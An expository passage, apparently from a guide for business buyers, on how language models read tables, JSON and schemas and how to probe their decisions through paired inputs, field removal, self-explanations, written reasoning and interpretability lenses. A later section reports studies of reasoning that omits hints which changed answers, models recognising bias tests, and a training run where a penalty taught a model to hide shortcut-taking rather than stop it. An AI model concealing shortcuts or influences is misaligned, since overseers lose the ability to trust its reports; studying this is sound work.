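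In *Questionnaire meets LLM*, Nguyen, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) put answers from five surveys into six formats and set six tasks, such as finding one person's answer or everyone who met two conditions. No format was best for every task. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini looked up single answers best in HTML (75.4 per cent) and worst in Turtle (66.6 per cent), a notation that writes each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. But the model did best with Turtle when finding people whose answers met a numerical condition.

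That 8.8-point gap is the study's main figure for format. The percentages are consistent with 175 questions per task and format. With that many questions, the gap would be about 1.8 standard errors if the samples were independent. It is also the gap between the best and worst of six formats, so chance could account for much of it.

Other parts of the prompt had larger effects. Removing the marks that divided the prompt into sections lowered GPT-5-mini's scores by 7 to 17 points, depending on the task, and those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by 14 to 25. Without a worked example, GPT-5-mini's score on questions with two conditions fell from 72.6 to 47.4 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend having the model describe the data's structure before it answers, and report average gains of 3 to 4 per cent. Their detailed results don't support this for GPT-5-mini, which scored 85 per cent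 on a mental health survey with an ordinary worked example and at most 72 per cent with its own description.

*LTEM* (Kim, Kang and Jung, 2026) proposes an extension of Markdown that can mark merged cells. It compares this format with five existing ones on 1,089 synthetic tables and on 515 real ones from HiTab, an older collection drawn from Wikipedia and statistical reports. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting scientific papers, came last on the synthetic tables but second on the real ones. The synthetic-table scores were averaged over five models, and the paired results imply that one of them, Qwen3-235B, accounted for about five sixths of LaTeX's shortfall against the new format.

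The next table gives some of the scores for HTML and Markdown. Scores can be compared only within a row, because the tasks and the marking differ between rows.

| Test | Model | HTML | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleTables | Qwen3-32B | 92.0 | 90.4 |
| TeleTables | Llama 3.3 70B | 79.8 | 80.2 |
| T2R-bench | DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| T2R-bench | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.9 | 59.6 |
| Surveys, one answer | GPT-5-mini | 75.4 | 72.0 |
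| Surveys, two conditions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| Synthetic tables | Average of five | 81.2 | 81.0 |
| HiTab | Average of five | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The HiTab scores are low partly because an answer had to match the expected wording. When only the numbers counted, about half the answers were right.

### Why HTML and Markdown change places

HTML can state that a cell covers several rows or columns. Suppose a buyer's table has one heading, "Late deliveries", above separate columns for two years:

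```
<table>
<tr><th rowspan="2">Supplier</th><th colspan="2">Late deliveries</th></tr>
<tr><th>2024</th><th>2025</th></tr>
<tr><td>Halden Fasteners</td><td>5</td><td>3</td></tr>
</table>
```

Standard Markdown has no way to express this. A direct conversion leaves a blank:

```
| Supplier | Late deliveries | |
|---|---|---|
| | 2024 | 2025 |
| Halden Fasteners | 5 | 3 |
```

The Markdown doesn't show that "Late deliveries" also applies to 2025, and the row of years now looks like data. In the telecom standards, 28 per cent of the tables had multi-level headings and 13 per cent had rows grouped by merged cells. Ezzakri and colleagues attribute HTML's lead to its markup for these headings and groups.

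That explanation is plausible, but merged cells made little difference in the other test that isolated them. In Kim and colleagues' test, Markdown scored 78.3 per cent on the 593 synthetic tables with merged cells, and their extended version scored 78.7. Models may be able to guess what a blank heading means from its position. The questions may also have been too easy to reveal a difference, because the researchers kept only those that two small models had answered correctly.

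Format matters more when a model writes a complex table than when it reads one. Five models answered the HiTab questions almost equally well from HTML and Markdown. But when three models rebuilt HiTab tables from descriptions, their HTML tables were on average 91 per cent similar to the reference tables, and their Markdown tables only 55 per cent.

A model's context holds more of a long table in Markdown than in HTML, about 70 per cent more at the token counts in TeleTables. This may partly explain Markdown's lead in T2R-bench, where Zhang and colleagues cut off any table that exceeded a model's context limit and 38 tables had more than 50,000 cells. The published comparison averages over tables of every size, so it can't show whether truncation contributed to that lead.

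A model's training may also matter. Ezzakri and colleagues suggest that the Llama models were trained on more Markdown, but they did not test this.

The differences between formats are small enough that a buyer is usually better off simplifying the table than searching for the best format. Changing the headings to "Late deliveries 2024" and "Late deliveries 2025" makes the Markdown version complete. HTML is worth its extra tokens when a table has too many merged cells to rewrite by hand, or when the model has to produce such a table.

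### Models and people on nested records

Tables are fairly flat, but business software often stores records inside other records, such as the items within an order within a customer's account. *StrucText-Eval* (Gu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used generated data of this kind in eight notations, including JSON, YAML and LaTeX. Its 29 tasks included following a path through the levels, joining two tables and finding syntax errors. Most of the content was meaningless strings, so a model could not guess an answer from the words' meaning.

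On the harder of two main test sets, people scored 92.6 per cent (95.7 in one passage of the paper) and GPT-4o scored 51.1. Given three worked examples of similar difficulty, GPT-4o scored 69.5 per cent. With three short ones it scored 49.7, so seeing the layout of an answer was not enough to help. People were far better than GPT-4o at copying out a particular part of a document, but about equal to it at joining tables and counting. Gu and colleagues write that they did all the study's manual work themselves, so the human score may come from people who knew the tasks unusually well.

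The models in this comparison date from 2024. Nobody seems to have published scores on the hard set for the models of 2026, so the gap of more than 40 points may be out of date. *T2S-Bench & Structure-of-Thought* (2026) ran a related test in which 45 models turned text into a set of items and the links between them. Extracting this structure was still the weakest step. Models that found more of the right items also answered more reasoning questions correctly, but stronger models may simply be better at both.

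### Reading a record or writing code to query it

A buyer who asks which of 1,000 suppliers were late more than twice can have the model read all the records and answer. Or the model can write a short program, which ordinary software then runs on the file:

```
[s["supplier"] for s in records if s["late_deliveries_2025"] > 2]
```

This line lists each supplier in the records with more than two late deliveries. If it is correct, it works equally well on ten records or a million.

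In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) compared having models read data directly with having them write code to process it. They tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about real JSON data, typically tens of thousands of characters long, from services such as hotel booking, car rental and company filings. The difference between methods is 3 to 50 per cent in the abstract, a range later work has cited, but 2 to 47 per cent in the results section. Code was better overall for 13 of the 15 models, but reading was better for ten models on questions that asked for a single stored value.

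The table shows the pattern in GPT-4o's results. It gives the share of questions GPT-4o answered correctly with one method but not the other when the prompt also described the data's fields.

| Kind of question | Right only by reading | Right only with code |
|---|---|---|
| Look up one value | 14% | 1% |
| Find matching records | 8% | 26% |
| Count or combine records | 2% | 40% |

Some of code's advantage came from strict marking, which rejected right answers surrounded by extra words. Kate and colleagues also tried accepting any reply that contained the right answer. Under this rule, reading beat code on counting and combining for five of the 15 models, and for ten when the models reasoned step by step first. The rule favors long replies, which may contain wrong answers alongside the right one. Still, these results suggest that models that can reason through the records before answering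 need code less than the headline figure implies. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the difference further.

Models also read longer data less accurately. When the data grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy in direct reading fell by 7 per cent and Mistral Large's by 91 per cent. In another test, Kate and colleagues removed every field that the question did not need. This cut the data to a twelfth of its length and raised accuracy by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. They used the known answers to decide which fields to keep, so these gains are an upper limit. A buyer who knows that a question concerns only deliveries can still get some of the benefit by deleting the other columns first.

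Code also makes an answer easier to understand. The buyer, or a colleague who reads code, can see that the line above counts only 2025 and leaves out suppliers with exactly two late deliveries. The line is a faithful explanation of how the list came about, because running it produced the list, but it doesn't explain why the model chose that field or that limit. The buyer should run such code where it can't damage other files, since a model's code isn't guaranteed to be safe.

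### Answers in a fixed structure

Companies also ask models for structured answers, often because another program has to read them. A schema describes the form an answer must take, such as which fields it contains and which values each field allows. Structured input and structured answers are independent, since a model can answer in JSON about a plain letter or in prose about a spreadsheet.

Software can enforce a schema while the model is writing. At each step it works out which tokens could continue a valid answer, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the rest:

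new probability(*y*) = probability(*y*) / sum of probability(*v*) over all permitted tokens *v*

After an opening brace, for example, the only permitted token might be a quotation mark. Willard and Louf's *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) describes how to prepare the lists of permitted tokens in advance, so that the check adds little time.

This guarantees the form of a finished answer but not its content. Suppose the buyer's schema allows only "yes" or "no" in the field "renew", and treat each possible value as one token. Without the schema, the model would write "unclear" with probability 0.90, "no" with 0.06 and "yes" with 0.04. The schema rules out "unclear", which raises "no" to 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60 and "yes" to 0.40. The buyer receives "no", with no sign that the model would nearly always have written "unclear". Adding "cannot tell" to the permitted values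 avoids this.

Tam, Wu and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that models solved fewer reasoning problems when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, although the restriction helped on some classification tasks. Part of the harm came from field order. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not affect the answer. The company .txt, which makes software for enforcing schemas, replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the study had used different prompts for free and structured answers. In the company's own tests with matching prompts, structured answers did slightly better than free ones.

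The company stands to gain from that result, but its objection is sound. The two findings are compatible. A schema that leaves no room for working probably does hurt performance on problems that need several steps, but one that starts with a free-text field for the working doesn't necessarily do so. A buyer who wants reasons should therefore put the "reasons" field before the "renew" field.

*Format Matters* (Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice among structured formats also affects scores, by between 2 and 46 F1 points depending on the model and the benchmark. The study had 13 open-weight models extract items such as names from text and return them as JSON, XML or simple pairs of labels and values. The benchmarks covered the analysis of spoken requests and the recognition of names.

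F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the extracted items that are right, and recall is the share of the items in the text that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a contract contains ten deadlines and a model lists eight dates, six of them right, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67, or 67 points. A model can't get a high F1 by listing everything or by listing only the item most likely to be right.

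A 46-point swing may partly reflect formatting errors rather than a worse understanding of the text. A program has to read each reply before marking it, and one missing bracket may make every item in the reply unreadable. For a company that feeds the answers into its own software, though, an unreadable reply is as useless as a wrong one. Lepagnol and colleagues propose using a small set of examples to choose the format for each model and task, which is sensible because the effect varied so much.

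Stronger models may be less sensitive to format here as well. *LLMs are Better Than You Think* (2025) compares three ways of marking the disease names in medical texts. GPT-4o-mini scored 77.6 with JSON and 71.3 with tags inserted into the text, while the larger GPT-4o scored 82.7 and 80.1.

A schema can also reduce how much of a query the model has to write. The model fills in a short form, and ordinary code builds the query from it. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, tested this with Joern, a tool for searching the source code of programs. Four open-weight models received 20 requests in plain English, three times each. With the form, Qwen 2.5 72B returned the right results for 58 per cent of the requests, against 43 per cent when it wrote the queries itself. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 30 to 55 per cent. The two small models gained only 3 to 5 points, largely because they often filled in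 the form incorrectly. The software checked each finished form and asked again if it was invalid, for up to three attempts, rather than enforcing the schema token by token.

A gain of 15 points on 20 requests is only three requests, which could easily be chance. Narasimhan also built the form to cover every request in the test, while real users would sometimes ask for things it doesn't provide. But the design has the same appeal as code and is easier to read. A buyer who sees "field: late deliveries, year: 2025, more than: 2" can tell whether the model has interpreted the question correctly without knowing any programming language.

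### What tidy structure cannot repair

The following record is valid JSON, and any of the models above could parse it:

```
{
  "supplier": "Halden Fasteners",
  "terms": 45,
  "late": 3,
  "end": "03/04/2027",
  "value": 1200
}
```

The record doesn't show whether "late" counts deliveries or days, or whether "value" is in euros or thousands of euros. A British reader would read the date as 3 April and an American as 4 March. If Halden was late eight times and somebody typed 3, nothing in the record would reveal the mistake. Converting the record to HTML or Markdown would fix none of these problems. Clearer field names such as "late_deliveries_2025" and "contract_value_eur" would remove some of the ambiguity, but only a comparison with the delivery notes would reveal the wrong number.

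Kate and colleagues found such faults in real data. Ambiguous names were one of the three most common sources of error in the 50 wrong answers they examined by hand. The hotel data had fields called "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy", and a model asked for the name could easily pick the wrong one. The service also stored prices as text that began with "USD", so a program that expected a number would fail or need an extra step to remove the letters. When the prompt included a description of the fields and their types, all 15 models wrote more accurate code. They did better still with the full data, partly because the description did not mention the "USD".

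This is the closest the research on these benchmarks comes to measuring the effect of faulty data, but it doesn't isolate any one fault. Isolating a fault would require testing a model on the same records with and without it, which a company can do with its own files. If removing the currency from a record doesn't change the model's answer about cost, the model either didn't use the currency or assumed one when it was missing, and the buyer should find out which.

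Converting a document can introduce errors. In TeleTables, 38 per cent of the tables had notes that qualified their values. If a conversion to JSON keeps the cells of a purchasing table but drops the note "excludes December", the yearly total will be wrong.

### What benchmarks leave out

Researchers need questions with one right answer to mark answers automatically, so they remove many of the difficulties of ordinary work. Nguyen and colleagues discarded survey responses with too many blanks so that they could attribute errors to the model and not to missing information. Zhang and colleagues dropped files in which more than 60 per cent of the cells were empty. The telecoms experts rejected any question with two defensible answers. Kate and colleagues left out about a fifth of the data they had collected because it would not fit into a context of 65,000 tokens.

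Each of these decisions makes the benchmark better for comparing models but worse for predicting how a model will do in a particular office. A purchasing department, for example, may list suppliers under two spellings, use abbreviations that only its staff understand, and keep an old spreadsheet that contradicts the new one. Its questions are often vague, and the right response may be to ask what the buyer means, which none of the tests above rewards. Kim and colleagues saw their own ranking change between two collections of tables, and they advise testing formats again on data like one's own.

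A buyer's test of a model should include the cases that benchmarks exclude. The buyer could take real records, delete the payment terms from some, add a conflicting date to others, and write down the correct response to each before running the model. The correct response will often be "the file does not say" or "the two dates disagree". A model that scores well on complete records may still fill gaps with plausible guesses.

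## What can be learned from outputs alone

A benchmark score gives a model's average performance, but a buyer may need to know why a model rejected a particular supplier. With only a chat window or a programming interface, the buyer can change the supplier's record, remove parts of it, or ask the model for its reasons. The first two are experiments, and the buyer can also use them to check the model's stated reasons.

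### Changing one field

In a paired-input test, the buyer makes two copies of a record that differ in one field, gives each copy to the model in a new conversation, and compares the answers. Because replies can vary, one run of each copy isn't enough. In this invented example, the buyer runs Halden's record 20 times with three late deliveries and 20 times with none:

| Late deliveries in 2025 | "Renew" | "Do not renew" |
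|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 0 | 15 | 5 |

The difference of 11 replies is too large to be plausible as sampling error, so the late deliveries affected the answer about Halden.

The same may not be true of other suppliers. The buyer therefore takes 100 records, makes a copy of each with no late deliveries and a copy with three, and counts the pairs:

| | "Renew" with three late | "Do not renew" with three late |
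|---|---|---|
| "Renew" with none late | 58 | 17 |
| "Do not renew" with none late | 3 | 22 |

In 80 pairs the answer stayed the same, so the evidence of an effect comes from the other 20. If late deliveries made no difference, each of those 20 pairs would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 3 would occur about once in 400 tests. The renewal rate fell from 75 to 61 per cent, which is (17 − 3) / 100, or 14 percentage points.

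The model rejected three suppliers only when they had no late deliveries, which looks odd. The buyer can test whether this is chance by running pairs of identical copies. If about six in 100 of these pairs also get different decisions, three in each direction, random variation is enough to explain the odd cases.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used this design to test 14 models for racial bias. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented job applicants, described in JSON and identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94 per cent of pairs. It chose only the applicant with the White name for a telephone interview in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and seven clearly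 favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues ran each profile only once. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, to zero, so it should always pick the most probable one. But Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, point out that this setting does not guarantee identical replies, and two of the services they used added randomness they couldn't control. Random changes would fall about equally on both sides, so they can't explain a split of 953 to 443, but they could increase the number of pairs that disagree. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 15 per cent of pairs, and we can't tell how many of those differences were due to the name without repeated runs of identical profiles.

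Vohra and Ravikiran changed the names on applications for jobs, credit and emergency care, and gave the applications to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. When the models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic group.

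The models also seemed to recognise the more obvious tests. When four applications differed only in the name or only in a hobby, the models ranked all four equal every time. When asked what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. The buyer should therefore put the two copies of a record in separate conversations, because a model that receives both at once may just treat them alike.

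A finding of no effect means little unless the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting differences of known size in their data. Their analysis measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish differences of 0.10 or less from zero. A buyer can run a similar check by changing a field that ought to matter, such as marking the supplier as bankrupt. If the answers still don't change, something is wrong with the test or the model.

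Labelled fields make tests on this scale practical because a short program can change one value in each of 100 records. In prose, phrases such as "despite the delays" may still reflect the old value. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine open-weight models in which the prose of résumés still revealed applicants' demographic identity after the researchers removed identifying details. It also cites evidence that different cues for the same group change models' replies in different ways, so a test that changes only names can't rule out bias triggered by other cues, such as dialect.

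Changing one field can also produce an impossible record, such as one with no late deliveries and an on-time rate of 88 per cent. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided this by looking for real records that differed in at most two fields. A company with a large supplier file could do the same, although it may not find a close match for every supplier.

### Removing parts of the input

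A buyer who doesn't know which field to change can remove each one in turn and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. For an answer *y* and a field *f*,

effect(*f*) = P(*y* given the full record) − P(*y* given the record without *f*)

This is the earlier formula for a token's influence, with probabilities instead of scores and a whole field instead of a token. Here are invented figures for the answer "no" about Halden:

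| Field removed | Probability of "no" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | |
| Late deliveries | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Payment terms | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Contract end | 0.83 | −0.03 |

The late deliveries contributed most to the rejection. The contract's end date had a negative effect, meaning that including it made a rejection slightly less likely.

If the provider returns token probabilities and the model answers in one word, each row of the table needs only one run. Otherwise, the buyer can run each version many times and measure the share of "no" replies. With 100 runs per version, that share can vary by several percentage points by chance, so the two small effects in the table would be indistinguishable from zero.

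Token probabilities can mislead when a model writes out its reasoning before the answer. That reasoning usually determines the answer, so "no" may have a probability close to 1 even if other runs of the same prompt would end in "yes". Repeated runs are a better measure of how likely each answer is.

Removing a detail can also give a different result from replacing it. Deleting the line about late deliveries shows how the model answers without the number, while changing 3 to 0 shows how it answers about a punctual supplier. A model might treat the missing number as a warning sign.

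A more serious problem arises when two fields carry the same information. Suppose Halden made 25 deliveries, three of them late, and the record also gives its on-time rate as 88 per cent:

| Removed | Probability of "no" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | |
| Late deliveries | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| On-time rate | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A buyer who removed one field at a time would conclude that Halden's delivery record hardly mattered, when it was the main reason for the rejection. The delivery record and a related field are each enough to produce the "no", so removing only one doesn't change the answer. The buyer can avoid this mistake by removing related fields together.

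To divide the joint effect of 0.50 between the two fields, the buyer can average over the order of removal. Removing the late deliveries first lowers the probability by 0.02. Removing them after the on-time rate lowers it by 0.79 − 0.30 = 0.49, so their average effect is 0.255. The same calculation gives 0.245 for the on-time rate, and the two add up to 0.50. Game theorists call these averages Shapley values, and SHAP, a widely used explanation tool, estimates them. An exact calculation requires testing every combination of fields, or 1,024 versions of a record with ten fields and over a million with 20, so such tools often test only a sample. With six columns of supplier data, grouping the obviously related ones is easier than calculating Shapley values.

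Some fields matter only in combination. If a model rejects suppliers that have both late deliveries and no penalty clause, but accepts those with only one of these faults, removing either field could turn a rejection into an acceptance. The effects of removing each field separately would then add up to more than the effect of removing both.

### Asking the model why

Asking a model to explain its answer takes much less work than either kind of experiment. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such explanations help people. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no general-knowledge question and predicted how it would answer a related question. They then predicted again after seeing GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from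 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700.

A gain of two points could easily be chance. The explanations also always came in the second round, so a second look at the question may have contributed to either increase. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, but they sometimes misled volunteers. One volunteer predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a detail that didn't determine GPT-4's answer.

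GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the accuracy figures may not apply to current models. I think the increase in confidence is more likely to apply to them, since they write at least as persuasively.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the questions were about records, for example whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Each model gave an answer and an explanation, and five other models then predicted its answer to a similar record, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

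gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 of a possible 0.20, or 30 per cent. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37 per cent. This is more encouraging than the result with the volunteers, and records are closer to a buyer's work than general knowledge is. But the predictors were language models, and people may use explanations less well.

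Most of the gain did not depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. At least 88 per cent of the gain remained in each of the five model families. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. This seems right, but the advantage is small. Most of the benefit probably comes from having any sensible account of the case, and such an account helps least when the model does not behave sensibly.

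Between about 5 and 15 per cent of each model's explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong when given the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that it should not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers tested a paired input with the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve, which showed that the stated principle did not govern its choices.

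A buyer can make a model's explanation easier to test by asking which small change to the record would reverse its answer, then giving the model the changed record. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tried this with ten older open-weight models, which judged film reviews and the logical relation between sentences. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of edits that reversed the answer.

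When Kalyvas and colleagues had the models identify their main reasons before editing, the edits became smaller and matched people's reasons better, but tended to reverse the answer less often. So an explanation can become more convincing to a reader while becoming less accurate about the model. Even an edit that does reverse the answer may be larger than necessary. If the model replies that it would accept Halden with no late deliveries, the buyer should test none, one and two.

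### Reading the written reasoning

Unlike an explanation requested afterwards, the reasoning that a reasoning model writes before its answer can affect that answer. But the model can still use part of the prompt without mentioning it in the reasoning.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested how often models' written reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent.

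Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints towards a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79.4 per cent when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 per cent when the model was told it had chosen that option before.

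DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, almost twice its score in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) had reported 59 per cent. The score also depends on the marking method, as a second automatic method gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent for the same replies that had scored 69.7. Each percentage describes a model under one particular test, so it is a mistake to quote it as a general measure of the model's honesty.

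By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young calls this suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, users whose provider hides the reasoning don't see most of these acknowledgements.

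Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well in training without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the share of shortcuts the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 per cent, so the penalty had taught the model to write less about shortcuts but not to take fewer of them.

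In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The company's post and report are both about Gemini 4 Argon, but the affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Users of a closed model cannot check whether its developer has followed such a policy.

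Written reasoning is still useful evidence. Even at the end of Google's run, the reasoning mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts. In Chua and Evans' test, DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Mayne and colleagues found that reasoning texts, like explanations, helped other models predict a model's answers.

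Mentions in the model's reasoning are more informative than omissions. If the reasoning about Halden mentions the supplier's country, the buyer has found a possible influence that may not have occurred to anyone, and can change the country in a paired-input test to see whether it matters. If the reasoning never mentions the country, the model may still have used it, and a buyer who needs to rule that out has to run the same test.

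## Methods that read a model's internal state

When a model's written reasoning about Halden never mentions the supplier's country, someone with access to the model's activations can look for the country there. The task is to turn thousands of numbers into something a person can read. The main methods differ in how much preparation they need and in what they produce:

| Method | Preparation | What the reader sees |
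|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | A ranked list of tokens |
| Jacobian lens | One grid of numbers for each layer, calculated once | A ranked list of tokens |
| Sparse autoencoder | A second network, trained on the model's activations, and labels for its features | A few labelled features with their strengths |
| Trait vector | Two sets of contrasting replies | A score |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two retrained copies of the model | A few short paragraphs |

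Outsiders can normally use these methods only on open-weight models.

### The logit lens

A model normally scores the possible next tokens only after its last layer. The logit lens, named after the technical term for those scores, does this earlier. Its user takes the activation from an intermediate layer ℓ, written *h*(ℓ), and applies the model's own final step to it as if the remaining layers did not exist:

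score(*y*, ℓ) = *h*(ℓ) · *w*(*y*)

This is the formula for the model's ordinary output, except that the activation comes from layer ℓ. (Models also rescale the activation just before this step, which the formula leaves out.)

The reader sees a grid with a column for each input token, a row for each layer, and the highest-scoring token in each cell. In the column just before the answer about Halden, for example, "no" might first be the highest-scoring token at layer 60 of 80.

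The logit lens works because each layer adds its results to the activation it receives, so an activation near the end is already close to its final form. Earlier layers may hold the same information in a form that later layers have yet to convert. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found the method quite useful in practice but less reliable in earlier layers.

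Not every cell is a step in the model's reasoning. Some token always has the highest score, even when the scores are meaningless, so a row of odd words from an early layer may not be informative about the model. Even if "no" has the highest score at layer 60, the remaining 20 layers can still change the answer.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, designed the Jacobian lens to make the missing conversion. Someone has to fit it to each model. They ran the model on 1,000 texts and calculated how a tiny change in an activation at layer ℓ would change the last-layer activations for the same token and for every later one. Mathematicians call a grid of such rates of change a Jacobian. Averaging over all the tokens and texts gives one grid for each layer, *J*(ℓ), which the user multiplies by an activation before applying the final step:

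score(*y*, ℓ) = (*J*(ℓ) *h*(ℓ)) · *w*(*y*)

The Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens if *J*(ℓ) left every activation unchanged. Suppose instead that each activation has only two numbers and the later layers swap them. Let *w*("web") be (1, 0) and *w*("spider") be (0, 1). For the activation (3, 1), the logit lens gives "web" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 1. The Jacobian lens first swaps the numbers to (1, 3), so "spider" gets 3 and "web" gets 1.

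One of the paper's examples is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes with "8". The lens's readout at intermediate layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, the answer changed to "6", so in this case the model was using what the lens displayed. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, reports that "spiders" also ranked first when it tested a Qwen model on the question.

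The lens can also show several steps in order. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the list about 71 per cent of the way through Claude Opus 4.5's layers, 42 at about 79 per cent, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

The Jacobian lens also differs from the logit lens in counting effects on later tokens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, explains why this helps, using the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" when it processes "Jordan", but "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word, so a method that looks only for the next word may miss it. According to the review, versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to a single token did only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests, so most of the measured improvement came from including later tokens.

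An older alternative, the tuned lens, trains a conversion for each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final answer and miss the intermediate step. The reviewer explains that such training picks up associations. If activations containing "spider" usually lead to certain outputs, the tuned lens will show those outputs even at a layer where the model has not yet computed them. The Jacobian lens instead measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that later computation.

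The list of tokens is only a partial account of what the model is processing, though readers can easily mistake it for a complete one. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just show the next token. Even in the layers between, a small set of the lens's tokens accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations, a measure of how much they differ from one another. The lens also has no entry for a concept without a token of its own. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, and when the reviewer's team fitted the lens to a Qwen model, phrases meaning "what does it mean" appeared after ambiguous sentences. A model with an English vocabulary might represent the same thing without the lens being able to show it.

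The reviewer also expects false positives, and rates the lens as clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them. One reader tested the lens on a small Qwen model that followed hints without acknowledging them. In a comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the reader reported that the lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behaviour, while a method that used only the words in the transcript scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. A single test on a small model can't settle the question, but it shows why a tool that reads activations should have to outperform one that reads only the text.

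### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can describe a model's internal state in terms beyond the model's vocabulary. An autoencoder is a network trained to convert its input into a restricted form and then reconstruct the input from that form. In a sparse autoencoder, the input is an activation and the restricted form is a long list of features, nearly all of which must be zero.

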